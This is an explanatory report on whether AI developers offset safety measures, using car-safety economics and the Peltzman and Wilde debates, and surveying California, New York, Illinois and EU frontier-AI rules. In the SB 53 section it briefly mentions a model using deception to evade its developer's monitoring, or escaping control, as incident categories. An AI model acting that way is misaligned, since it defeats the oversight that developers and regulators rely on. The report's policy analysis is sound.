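# Offsetting of Legally Required and Voluntarily Adopted AI Safety Measures

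## The original argument about safety devices imposed by law

Offsetting is a change in behaviour, caused by a safety measure, that cancels some or all of the risk reduction the measure would otherwise bring. For example, a driver with better brakes may follow the car ahead more closely. An AI developer (a company that trains and releases large AI models) may install a filter against dangerous requests and then release a more capable model sooner than it would have without the filter.

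Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require AI developers to take certain safety measures, or soon will, and developers take others voluntarily. A *required measure* is one that a law obliges the developer to take, with a penalty for not taking it. A *chosen measure* is one that the developer adopts without legal obligation and may withdraw. If developers offset the two differently, then making a voluntary practice legally required changes how much safety it delivers, even when the practice itself stays the same. Nobody appears to have measured that difference for AI developers, but economists have argued for half a century about a closely related question concerning American cars.

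### Peltzman's claim

In the mid to late 1960s, the US federal government required a set of safety features in new cars. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) lists them: seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column, a windshield that resists penetration, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel. Engineers estimated the benefits of these features by assuming that drivers would not change their behavior.

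Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, objected to the assumption that safety devices leave drivers' behavior unchanged. The abstract of his paper "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation" (1975), reprinted in LibreTexts' textbook chapter *Automobile Safety Regulation*, starts with engineers' estimate that annual highway deaths would be 20 percent higher without the compulsory devices. By that estimate, a country with 120 deaths and no devices should have had 100 deaths with them. Peltzman and Strong recount in *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, a much later interview, that Peltzman had asked a research assistant to estimate what the country's death rate would have been without belts and compare it with the actual rate. The assistant could not find any benefit. Peltzman concluded that the offsets to the predicted benefit were "virtually complete".

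Year-to-year figures suggested that the rules saved some people inside cars but led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents. This is what one would expect if people drove more aggressively in safer cars, since a padded dashboard doesn't protect pedestrians. Peltzman's cross-section data, which compare places within the same period, did not show this pattern, and critics soon focused on the mismatch.

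Others had similar ideas before Peltzman. Keeler (1993), in *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment*, credits Lester Lave and W. E. Weber with the first version in 1970, and Peltzman with developing it more fully. In 1949, the road-safety writer Smeed had granted that drivers will nearly always use up some of the benefit of a road improvement by going faster, but he saw no reason why they should use up exactly all of it.

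### How a driver could spend the whole gain

Peltzman described a driver who wants both a low chance of dying and more "driving intensity", his term for what includes speed and thrills, though the two goals conflict. In a simple LibreTexts model of this trade-off, *r* is the risk of an accident (from 0 to 1), *I* is intensity and *S* is how safe the car is. They are related by *I* = *S* × *r*, so a safer car allows more intensity at the same risk. The driver's satisfaction is (1 − *r*) × *I*.

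Substituting the first expression into the second gives satisfaction as *S* × *r* × (1 − *r*), which is greatest at *r* = 0.5 whatever the value of *S*. (The risk is unrealistically high so that the graph is easy to read.) When *S* = 1, the driver picks a risk of 50 percent and an intensity of 0.5. If *S* doubles, an engineer who assumes intensity stays at 0.5 expects risk to fall to 25 percent. The driver in the model instead uses all of the added safety to go faster, doubling intensity and keeping risk at 50 percent.

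This result depends heavily on the formula for satisfaction. Because *S* multiplies the whole expression, it does not affect the level of risk the driver chooses, so no car, however safe, would lower that risk. Suppose instead that extra speed loses its appeal faster, with satisfaction equal to −1/*I* − 4*r*. The driver again starts at a risk of 50 percent. After the car becomes twice as safe, the best choice is a risk of about 35 percent, so the driver's response cancels about two fifths of the expected improvement. Since both drivers respond rationally to the device, LibreTexts leaves the size of the response to be determined from data.

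Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, by an economist who attended the workshop where Peltzman first presented his results, points out that faster driving benefits the driver by saving time. Peltzman was asking whether the law had achieved its stated aim of fewer deaths and serious injuries, not weighing its costs and benefits.

### Two offsets, and the people who had not chosen the device

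According to the 1975 abstract, the engineers had ignored two things. One is "nonregulatory demand for safety", meaning that people would have bought some of the devices even if the law had not required them. The other is how drivers respond to the devices once they have them.

Some of that demand was already visible around the time of the federal rules, when Time's essay *Why Cars Must-and Can-Be Made Safer* reported that 30 percent of the country's 90 million cars had seat belts. An engineer who credits a federal rule with the belts in all future cars therefore counts lives that the rule did not save. The number of such lives is hard to estimate because states had required belts before the federal government did, and some of those 27 million cars may have had belts only for that reason. Peltzman returned to the point decades later in *Regulation and the Wealth of Nations* (2007), arguing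 that unregulated progress often brings the benefits a regulation was meant to bring, though more slowly and quietly.

Only the drivers' response counts as offsetting in this report. The engineers also overestimated the rule's effect because their baseline left out the demand for safety that would have existed without the rule.

Both points depend on which drivers the rule affects. A driver who would have bought seat belts anyway would have had the same protection and driven the same way without the rule, so it neither saves lives in her car nor makes her drive faster. The rule has an effect only through drivers who would not have chosen the device. They get more protection than they were willing to pay for and, on Peltzman's account, give up some of it by driving faster. Peltzman (1975) made this link explicit in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, a monograph published that December. He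 argued that regulation had plausibly lowered the real cost of an accident by more than market forces would have permitted, and had thereby prompted the drivers' response.

The mechanism does not depend on a law, although readers often take this as an argument about compulsion. A driver who buys seat belts voluntarily is also less likely to be badly hurt in a crash, and she too may drive faster once they are fitted. The law matters in the 1975 argument because it determines who gets the device. A national death rate cannot show whether a compelled driver responds more strongly than a volunteer to the same belt.

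### How the estimate fared

The finding of a complete offset held up poorly under later criticism. In *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study*, an exchange between Joksch and Peltzman (1976), Joksch rebuilt the year-by-year regressions and found them unstable. He objected that Peltzman had chosen some variables arbitrarily and left out important factors, and that the two kinds of data gave conflicting results on factors that mattered. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, went further and called the conclusions unwarranted. He argued that data Peltzman had not considered showed that the standards reduced deaths, and that the theory of driver behaviour had no empirical support.

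Economists who reanalysed the data mostly reached conclusions between those of the two camps. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting in the year-by-year data, but the engineering effects of the devices appeared to "swamp" it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, applied Peltzman's own basic model to a richer data set and found little or no offsetting. By contrast, Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*, judged offsetting to be quantitatively important, but acknowledged that their estimate was imprecise and that the form of the equation played a prominent part.

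That admission helps to explain why the dispute lasted so long. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) observed that most tests had found offsetting but had relied on aggregate data. Such data cannot show whether the drivers whose cars gained belts were the ones who began to drive more aggressively. Because the results depend heavily on the choice of variables, their direction is more reliable than their size, and they give good support only for a partial offset, not a complete one.

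In the interview with Strong, Peltzman later called the paper "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. He stood by the question and the theory, and said his critics disputed only the magnitude, though Robertson had disputed the theory itself. He also remembered the result slightly differently, recalling no net change in driver deaths, whereas some occupants' lives were saved according to the 1975 abstract. Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences*, by his colleague Randall Kroszner, reports that Peltzman accepted criticisms of how he had used the data, and that seat belts did save lives, with part of the benefit lost to more reckless driving.

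### The offset rate, and three things that resemble offsetting

These positions are easier to compare using the *offset rate*, the share of the expected risk reduction lost through changed behaviour. If engineers expect a device to prevent 100 deaths a year, but it prevents only 70 because people drive differently, the rate is 30/100, or 0.3. A rate of 0 means no offsetting, 1 means the entire expected reduction is lost, and anything above 1 means the measure has raised risk. Peltzman's 1975 estimate amounts to a rate of about 1 and Garbacz's to a rate near 0.

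Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), a chapter from the book *Traffic Safety and the Driver*, uses a measure equivalent to the offset rate with the sign reversed, and its cases vary widely. In one experiment, drivers waited at a junction on a closed road and judged the last moment at which they would cross in front of an oncoming car. Better acceleration gave them an extra half-second of safety margin, but they accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, a rate of 0.74. The share of pedestrians hit was about twice as high at painted crossings as at unmarked ones, so the rate there was above 1. For laws requiring drivers to wear seat belts, the chapter's judgement converts to an offset rate between 0.1 and −0.2. A negative rate means that people became more careful, and the chapter suggests that fastening a belt may remind drivers that crashes happen.

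The rate counts only the part of the safety gain lost to changed behaviour, but a shortfall of 30 deaths can have other causes. Suppose carmakers had planned stronger door locks that would have saved 30 lives a year, but shelved them once the federal rules arrived. Deaths would fall by 70 instead of 100, even though drivers drove exactly as before. This is *crowding out*, which for AI means that a developer cuts its voluntary safety work because a required measure, or someone else's work, now serves the same purpose. It has a separate name because the developer has dropped a precaution rather than taken up a riskier activity.

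*Hollow compliance* means meeting the letter of a rule without producing the risk reduction it was meant to bring. For example, car manufacturers complied with the rules by fitting seat belts, but *Restraint-Use Laws, Use Rates, and Field Effectiveness* (Science Serving Society, 1991) notes that a belt reduces risk only when someone wears it. According to Time, only 36 percent of drivers who had belts used them all the time. An engineer who assumed that everyone would buckle up would see much less risk reduction than expected, even if nobody drove faster.

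*Selection* is a difference between adopters and non-adopters that existed before the measure and can be mistaken for its effect. German insurance records showed higher crash rates for cars with anti-lock brakes than for similar cars without them. This could reflect offsetting at a rate above 1, but it could also be that riskier drivers chose to buy the brakes, in which case the comparison is weak evidence of the brakes' effect. Selection is the hardest of these problems to avoid when comparing chosen with required measures, because people who choose a measure differ from those who adopt it only when required.

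### The question for AI developers

A developer's *free margin* is any decision that affects risk and that the rule leaves to the developer, such as the release date or the autonomy given to a system. It corresponds to a driver's choice of speed. In the interview, Peltzman said he expects some offsetting from any regulation because it forbids people to do what they want but "doesn't take the basic incentive away". A developer that wants to be first to market still wants that after a law requires it to test its models.

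The analogy between cars and AI is loose in two ways. First, the car rules applied to manufacturers, while the offsetting came from drivers, who had little say in the design and perhaps little idea of how much safety it added. An AI developer both builds the required safeguard and chooses its voluntary measures, so it is better placed to relax the voluntary measures to offset the safeguard. Second, the driver in Peltzman's model risks his own injury or death, while much of the harm from a badly controlled AI system would fall on outsiders, who are more like pedestrians. The developer therefore has less reason to keep any of the gain as safety.

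Developers also differ in whether they would adopt a given safeguard without a legal requirement. A willing developer would have adopted it anyway, so on Peltzman's reasoning the law adds no protection for it to offset. An unwilling developer had considered the safeguard and rejected it. It now has more protection than it would have chosen, and may offset the extra by releasing the system earlier or giving it more freedom. The 1975 argument gives little guidance about a developer that was indifferent to the safeguard.

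There are three answers to whether developers offset legally required measures more than voluntary ones. The first is that they offset required measures more, because the law imposes a level of safety that unwilling developers never wanted. The second is that they offset voluntary measures more, because a developer may adopt a safeguard specifically so that it can do something riskier. The third is that whether the law requires a measure matters little in itself, and that the offset rate depends on what the safeguard does and which decisions it leaves open.

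## What AI laws require and what they leave to the developer

Most AI laws require the developer to write, publish and follow its own safety rules, whereas the American car rules of the 1960s specified the equipment that manufacturers had to fit. The developer sets out its rules in a *safety framework*, a document that lists the risks it tests for, the thresholds it uses, and the safeguards it applies when a threshold is reached.

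Under such a law, the developer decides what goes into its framework but risks a penalty for abandoning it. The framework is therefore a *hybrid measure*, one that the developer designs itself and is then legally required to publish or keep. Most of what the AI laws require is of this type.

Lawmakers took the idea of safety frameworks from the industry. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), opens with the finding that the major developers had already "voluntarily established" frameworks as a best practice, but that not all of them reported enough. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains almost the same finding. A developer that had already adopted a framework voluntarily therefore lost only the freedom to drop it. The laws add most for developers that had no framework or a thin one.

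### California's SB 53

SB 53 came into force on 1 January 2026 and has two thresholds. A *frontier model* is one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The count includes later rounds of training, so a model that took 8 × 10^25 operations to train and another 3 × 10^25 to refine qualifies, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26. A *large frontier developer* is a company that has trained or begun training such a model and whose revenue, combined with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

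A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

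The framework has to cover ten topics, but the developer decides the content. For example, the developer must describe how it sets the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, and it can set them wherever it likes. It must also describe how it reviews its safeguards before a release, but the statute names no safeguard that every developer must have. No clause forbids releasing a model above a given level of risk.

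The law penalizes a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", as well as one that publishes nothing, makes materially false statements or fails to report an incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. A promise that the developer chose to include in its framework is therefore binding for as long as it stays there.

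The developer can still remove a promise from its framework later. It must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of a material change, but it needs nobody's approval, and the new version may be weaker than the old one. Suppose a developer has promised to hold back any model that can help plan a cyberattack until a certain filter works. Releasing such a model without the filter would break the law, but the statute's wording would allow the developer to delete the promise, explain why and then release the model.

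Penalties for broken promises also give developers a reason to promise less. A company that commits to ten tests before each release and runs nine violates its framework, while a company that commits to five and runs all five complies. A hybrid measure can therefore become weaker without anyone breaking a rule. This is an inference from the text, not a finding about what companies do.

Other duties under SB 53 are closer to ordinary required measures. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model, stating the model's intended uses and any restrictions on its use. Large developers' reports must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

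Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or loss of control of a model counts as such an incident only if someone is killed or hurt. A model's use of deception to get around its developer's monitoring counts without any injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The definition is narrow enough that it might not cover a model breaking into another company's computers if nobody was injured.

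The maximum penalty of one million dollars is small for the companies concerned. It is 0.2 percent of the revenue at which a developer counts as large, although penalties for several violations could add up. Smaller frontier developers must also publish a basic report and disclose incidents, but the penalty clause applies only to large developers, so these duties hardly count as required measures for the smaller ones.

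*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains the reasoning behind this design. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law leaves them to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Even if both arguments are correct, the freedom to keep its safeguards up to date also lets a developer decide how much risk to accept.

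### New York and Illinois

Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that align the act with California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, the same ten topics for the framework, and the same duty to comply with that framework. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that earlier drafts also included third-party audits, whistleblower protections and higher fines.

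New York is stricter than California on some points. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations. A large developer must file a statement naming its owners and a contact for officials before developing, releasing or operating a frontier model in the state, and it pays $1,000 for each day the statement is missing. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act and can issue rules to implement it. The office can also add reporting requirements without a new law.

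Illinois's SB 315 passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 in May 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Governor Pritzker signed it on 6 July. The law requires incident reports, transparency reports and an ownership filing like New York's from 1 January 2027. It requires a framework from 1 January 2028, though any large developer covered by California's law will have one by then. The penalties match New York's.

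Illinois will also require an annual audit from 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires one. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent third-party auditor each year and give it access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Failing to commission the audit is punishable.

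The act's audit requirement is the clearest case in the three state laws of a required measure that takes real effort. However, the auditor checks only whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's framework section, which includes following its own framework, and assesses internal controls, such as whether senior staff have the power to enforce the rules. The act doesn't require an assessment of whether the framework's thresholds are strict enough, so a developer that sets lenient thresholds and keeps to them can pass.

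Federal law could still displace much of this. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. California and New York may also accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule in place of compliance with their own. Illinois may do the same for its whole act, but only if the federal rule includes independent audits. In November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that the federal government was still grappling with questions similar to those California faces in implementing SB 53.

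### Europe's binding duties and voluntary code

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties directly on companies that supply general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Article 53 applies to all these companies and mainly concerns documentation and copyright. Article 55 applies only to companies whose models have "systemic risk", which the act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. These companies must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

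These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power under Article 101 to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, far above what any of the three states can impose for a single violation.

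The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, describes in detail how to meet these duties. The European Commission divides it into chapters on transparency and copyright, which help developers comply with Article 53, and a chapter on safety and security, which helps them comply with Article 55. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that signing is voluntary. The law firm AKD writes in *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* that signatories have less administrative work and more legal certainty than they would if they showed compliance in other ways.

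A company that refuses to sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* must still satisfy Article 55 of the EU AI Act and find its own way to prove that it does. The Code's safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that even following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the act. Companies can choose only how to demonstrate compliance, so it would be a mistake to compare the two groups' behavior as if signatories were volunteers and the rest were uncommitted.

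The Code also relies on a framework that the developer writes, but it limits the content more than the American laws do. The framework must be "state-of-the-art", divide each systemic risk into tiers or justify another way of judging it, and give the criteria for deciding when a risk is acceptable. It must also outline the safeguards for each tier and estimate when the developer will have a model beyond the highest tier it has reached so far. The developer must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework.

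Before putting a model on the European market, a signatory to the Code identifies the systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. The Code thus makes release depend on the result of the assessment, although the developer still decides what level of risk is acceptable. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it weighs risk when it decides on a release, but the statute itself doesn't make the release depend on the result.

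The Code requires signatories to keep monitoring a model after release and to reassess their framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think it no longer works. One listed reason is a material change in how they develop models that could make the risk unacceptable. Of all these rules, this one comes closest to addressing offsetting directly, because a developer that responded to better safeguards by giving its models much more freedom might have to reassess its framework early.

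### When a safer model earns lighter duties

The Code normally requires independent outside experts to evaluate a model for systemic risk. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) gives two exceptions, which apply when the developer can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts or when the model is "already proven comparably safe". Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that developers also don't have to publish a summary of their framework and model report for a model that is "similarly safe or safer". The Code therefore requires less scrutiny of models proven to be safe. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the provision for safer models as a fairly broad clause that helps to focus the Code on the frontier.

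How a developer proves that a new model is similar to one already assessed matters for offsetting. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a copy of a Wikipedia article on Kris Yotam's wiki, the test depends partly on whether the two models perform comparably on benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, included this comparison under risk assessment in a framework document that it based on the Code and released for anyone to use.

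Suppose a developer has an assessed model and builds a second one with the same benchmark scores and better safeguards. If the second model qualifies for the exemption, the developer saves the time and cost of an outside evaluation and can release it earlier, which offsets some of the added safety. If the developer instead uses the better safeguards to justify a more capable model, the scores go up and it may lose the exemption. The clause would then encourage offsetting through earlier release and discourage offsetting through greater capability. No published study has measured either effect. The exemption covers only some of the Code's duties, and signatories must still complete the risk assessment, although they may reuse parts of earlier assessments that remain appropriate.

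### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit (2026), in *'Robust Internal Control'*, quoted Trump calling it "morally binding". No court can enforce the accord, and a company that signed can stop following it at any time without legal penalty, so its commitments are voluntary measures.

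The accord provides for an outside auditor as a voluntary commitment from 2026, and the Illinois act requires one from 2028. This is an unusually close match between a voluntary and a required measure, but a company that expects a compulsory audit in 2028 may hire an auditor in 2027 for that reason alone, and the two audits may not examine the same things.

State law can also apply indirectly to some voluntary promises. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. A large developer does not break state law by leaving the accord, but it could face a penalty if it then falsely claimed that an outside auditor was still checking its safeguards against catastrophic risk. If a developer copied its accord commitments into its California framework, they would become hybrid measures, at least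 until it revised the framework.

### The decisions that remain free

A developer can offset a safeguard only through its free margins. The table lists the main ones under each measure.

| Measure | Legal status | Who sets its content | Free margins left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (California since 2026, New York from 2027, Illinois from 2028) | Hybrid, with penalties for breaking it | The developer, on ten topics fixed by law | Release date, autonomy and internal use, except where the framework limits them; training just under 10^26 operations; other safety spending |
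| Transparency and incident reports (same states; Illinois from 2027) | Required, but only large developers face the main penalties | The law lists the items and the developer fills them in | Release date, autonomy, internal use, training just under the threshold, other safety spending |
| Annual audit (Illinois from 2028) | Required | The law sets the audit's scope, but the developer's framework is the main yardstick | The same as for the framework, including how strict to make it |
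| Risk assessment and mitigation (EU Article 55) | Required; the Code is a voluntary way to comply | The developer, within the Code's outline if it signs | Release date once it judges the risk acceptable; autonomy within the same limit; release outside the EU; training just under 10^25 operations; other safety spending |
| White House Accord | Chosen | The White House and the companies | All six margins |

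The *release date* is the most obvious choice left to the developer. None of the three states sets a waiting period, and a developer can publish the transparency report on the same day as the model. A developer that finishes its safeguards a month early can therefore release a month early. In Europe, a signatory must confirm its framework at least two weeks before a model goes on the market and complete the full risk assessment before launch, but no set interval is required between the assessment and the launch. A signatory that completes these steps faster can still launch sooner.

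*Autonomy* means how much a system may do without a person checking. The state laws count a serious cyberattack or crime by a system without meaningful human oversight as a catastrophic risk, so a framework has to address it. They don't limit how long a system may work unattended or which tools it may use. A developer that improved its monitoring could let its models run for a day between human checks instead of an hour, and stay within the law as long as its framework permitted this.

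Internal use is harder for outsiders to see. SB 53 requires the public report only when a developer "deploys" a model, meaning makes it available to a third party, so a company could use a powerful model in its own research for months before publishing anything about it. The company's framework must cover the risks of internal use, and it must send the state confidential summaries of any assessment of those risks, normally every three months. In California the developer can choose another reasonable schedule by itself, while New York's office must agree to any change.

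Developers have little room to avoid the laws within the United States by choosing the *place of release*. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in California, New York or Illinois, and so to practically every major developer in the world. Avoiding all three would mean giving up a large part of the American market. In contrast, a company can launch outside Europe before completing the Code's full risk assessment, which is required before a model goes on the European market. However, Code signatories also accept continuous duties during development.

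*Training just under a threshold* is possible because the law sets a sharp cutoff on a quantity that varies continuously. A model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations is almost the same as one trained with 1.01 × 10^26, but only the larger one is a frontier model under the state laws. The laws count only the computing power used in training, so a developer could stay below the limit and let the finished model use more computing power to work on each answer. Similarly, a well-funded company with few sales could stay below the revenue threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

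*Other safety spending* covers safety work beyond a developer's legal duties and the promises in its framework, such as research on how models reason or tests for risks the law doesn't name. None of the state laws sets a minimum budget for it. A developer could pay for its Illinois audit by cutting a voluntary testing programme of the same size, though this would be crowding out rather than offsetting. The Code goes somewhat further. According to the Future of Life Institute's overview, a signatory's duties include adequate resources and a strong risk culture. But a signatory could meet both duties while moving staff from voluntary research to the assessments the Code requires.

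## The view that required safeguards are offset more

The argument for this view assumes that a developer has already chosen the level of risk it wants, given the time and money that more safety would take. If a law then makes the developer safer than that, the developer uses the choices the law leaves open, such as the release date, to trade the unwanted safety for something it values more.

Suppose two developers install the same system for monitoring their models. One installs it because its managers think the risk of an undetected cyberattack is too high. The other had decided that the system wasn't worth a two-month delay, and installs it only because a law requires it. The second developer can recover part of the delay by shortening a round of testing whose length isn't set by law. The first could do the same, but it would give up some of the safety it installed the system to gain.

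Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, describes Dulisse's version of the driver's trade-off between safety and speed. In this version, a driver with a required device goes somewhat faster but is probably still safer than before, so the offset rate lies between 0 and 1.

People responded to mask orders during the COVID-19 pandemic by going out more, which the orders left them free to do. *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Yan, Bayham and colleagues, 2021) used phone location data and the different dates on which American states and counties issued their orders. It found that people subject to an order spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes at home on average and visited restaurants more. The study could not determine whether transmission rose or fell overall. It also didn't separate people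 who already wore masks from people who started because of the order, so it is evidence that people offset a legally required measure, but not that they offset it more because it was required.

The argument works only if the law makes the developer take less risk than it wanted to. Much of the new AI legislation may not do this, because a developer that sets its own thresholds can write a safety framework that allows the risk it already accepts, which leaves it with no unwanted safety to offset. The argument applies better where officials can find a developer's safeguards inadequate, as they may be able to under the EU's duty to reduce systemic risks.

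### Wilde's target level of risk

The psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed a stronger version of the argument, known as risk homeostasis. In *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis*, Wilde (1982) concluded that the accident rate ultimately depends on one factor, the population's *target level of risk*, which is the amount of risk people are willing to accept in return for the benefits of an activity. In his theory, a safety device makes a given action less dangerous but doesn't change the target, so people become less careful until the risk returns to the target.

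The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011), which presents the theory sympathetically, compares the process to a thermostat. Drivers compare the risk they perceive with the risk they accept, and drive more or less carefully to close any gap. Their combined actions produce the year's accident rate. After some delay, that rate affects how dangerous driving seems to them, and they adjust again. A slow or insensitive thermostat lets the temperature of a house swing widely, but the average changes only when someone changes the setting.

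The same article describes a hypothetical cigarette that is half as deadly. Smokers smoke twice as much in response, which leaves each smoker's risk unchanged. But fewer people quit and more people start, so total deaths from smoking rise. A safer AI model could similarly attract customers who would have considered the older model too unreliable. The developer's total risk would then depend on the number of users as well as the risk per user.

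According to the theory, safety improves permanently only if people come to want less risk. The ILO Encyclopaedia article suggests making risky behaviour more costly or less rewarding, and safe behaviour less costly or more rewarding. A law that requires a monitoring system does none of these directly, whereas a law that made developers pay for the harm they cause would raise the cost of risky behaviour. The article is sceptical of rules about specific behaviours, partly because they can never cover all undesirable behaviour. Any behaviour that such rules leave out is a free margin.

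Wilde's theory does not by itself imply that people offset required devices more than chosen ones. If their target level of risk stays the same, people offset both in full. They offset a chosen device less only when they adopt it because their target has fallen, since they then keep the safety it brings. The ILO article cites a study by Janssen in which habitual non-users of seat belts drove faster and closer to the car ahead once he made them wear belts. This is consistent with an unchanged target, but Dulisse's weaker version also predicts it.

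### How researchers have received the theory

Wilde's claim that risk returns completely to its old level has met strong opposition. In *Risk homeostasis hypothesis*, O'Neill and Williams of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety argued that drivers have no plausible way to learn that the national accident rate has changed and then act together to reverse the change. They also pointed out that a driver with an airbag still has reason to be careful, because she doesn't want to wreck her car. American road deaths per head fell by 26 percent between 1966 and 1987 and by another 18 percent after that, which a constant target level of risk does not explain.

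Wilde's defenders could reply that the target itself had fallen, but this is hard to test because nobody can observe the target separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. For this reason, Adams calls the theory "plausible but untestable" in *Risk homeostasis and the purpose of safety regulation*. The road-safety researcher Leonard Evans said that accident data refuted the theory. Wilde (1986) answered in *Notes on the Interpretation of Traffic Accident Data* that Evans's seven cases did not justify rejecting it, and that some were mistaken or consistent with it.

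Some experiments find the adjustment Wilde expected. In a Finnish study described by the ILO Encyclopaedia, researchers installed reflector posts along randomly selected sections of road totalling 548 km and compared them with 586 km without posts. Drivers went faster in the dark on the roads with posts, and the accident rate per kilometre did not fall. Drivers had not chosen the posts, and random selection makes it unlikely that the two sets of roads differed beforehand. Hoyes et al. reported in *Risk homeostasis theory* that people in a simulation overcompensated on specific driving behaviours, and counted this as support for the theory. The support is only indirect, since overcompensation in one behaviour does not mean that total risk returned to a fixed level.

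*Risk compensation* is a common name for the observable behaviour in which one precaution leads people to take another risk. Risk homeostasis is a psychological explanation for it. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* distinguishes the two and concludes, in its full title, that the compensation is "at best partial". Vrolix reports general agreement that road users adapt to some safety measures, despite controversy over Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis. There is reasonable evidence for partial offsetting but little for an offset rate fixed at 1.

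Two of the objections apply differently to AI developers. Many developers write down which risks they consider acceptable, so their target is easier to observe than a driver's, although managers may not follow the document. The feedback problem is worse for developers because AI catastrophes are too rare to produce an accident rate, so a developer has to judge its risk mainly from its own tests and from smaller incidents. The ILO article accepts that actual risk can remain above or below the target if people consistently misjudge it. A developer whose tests miss a danger could therefore run a higher risk than it wants for years.

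### When the law requires less than a developer already does

A developer can also respond to a required measure by cutting its own safety work. Suppose a developer would choose 10 units of safety if there were no law, and a law then requires 6. If the required units are perfect substitutes for its own, the developer cuts its voluntary work to 4 and still has 10 in total. A regulator who expected the law to raise the total to 16 would overestimate it by 6.

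If the law requires *R* units of safety, the developer voluntarily adds 10 − *R* units when *R* is below 10, and none otherwise. Its total safety stays at 10 until the requirement exceeds 10. A requirement of 12 raises the total to 12, a gain of only 2 units from 12 units of compulsory work.

So far this is only crowding out. Once the requirement exceeds 10, the developer has no voluntary safety left to cut. To offset the 2 extra units, it has to use a free margin, for example by releasing the model sooner. The argument about unwilling developers therefore applies only to the part of a requirement above what a developer would have done anyway. If the developer offsets half of that part, the 12 required units add 1 unit of safety.

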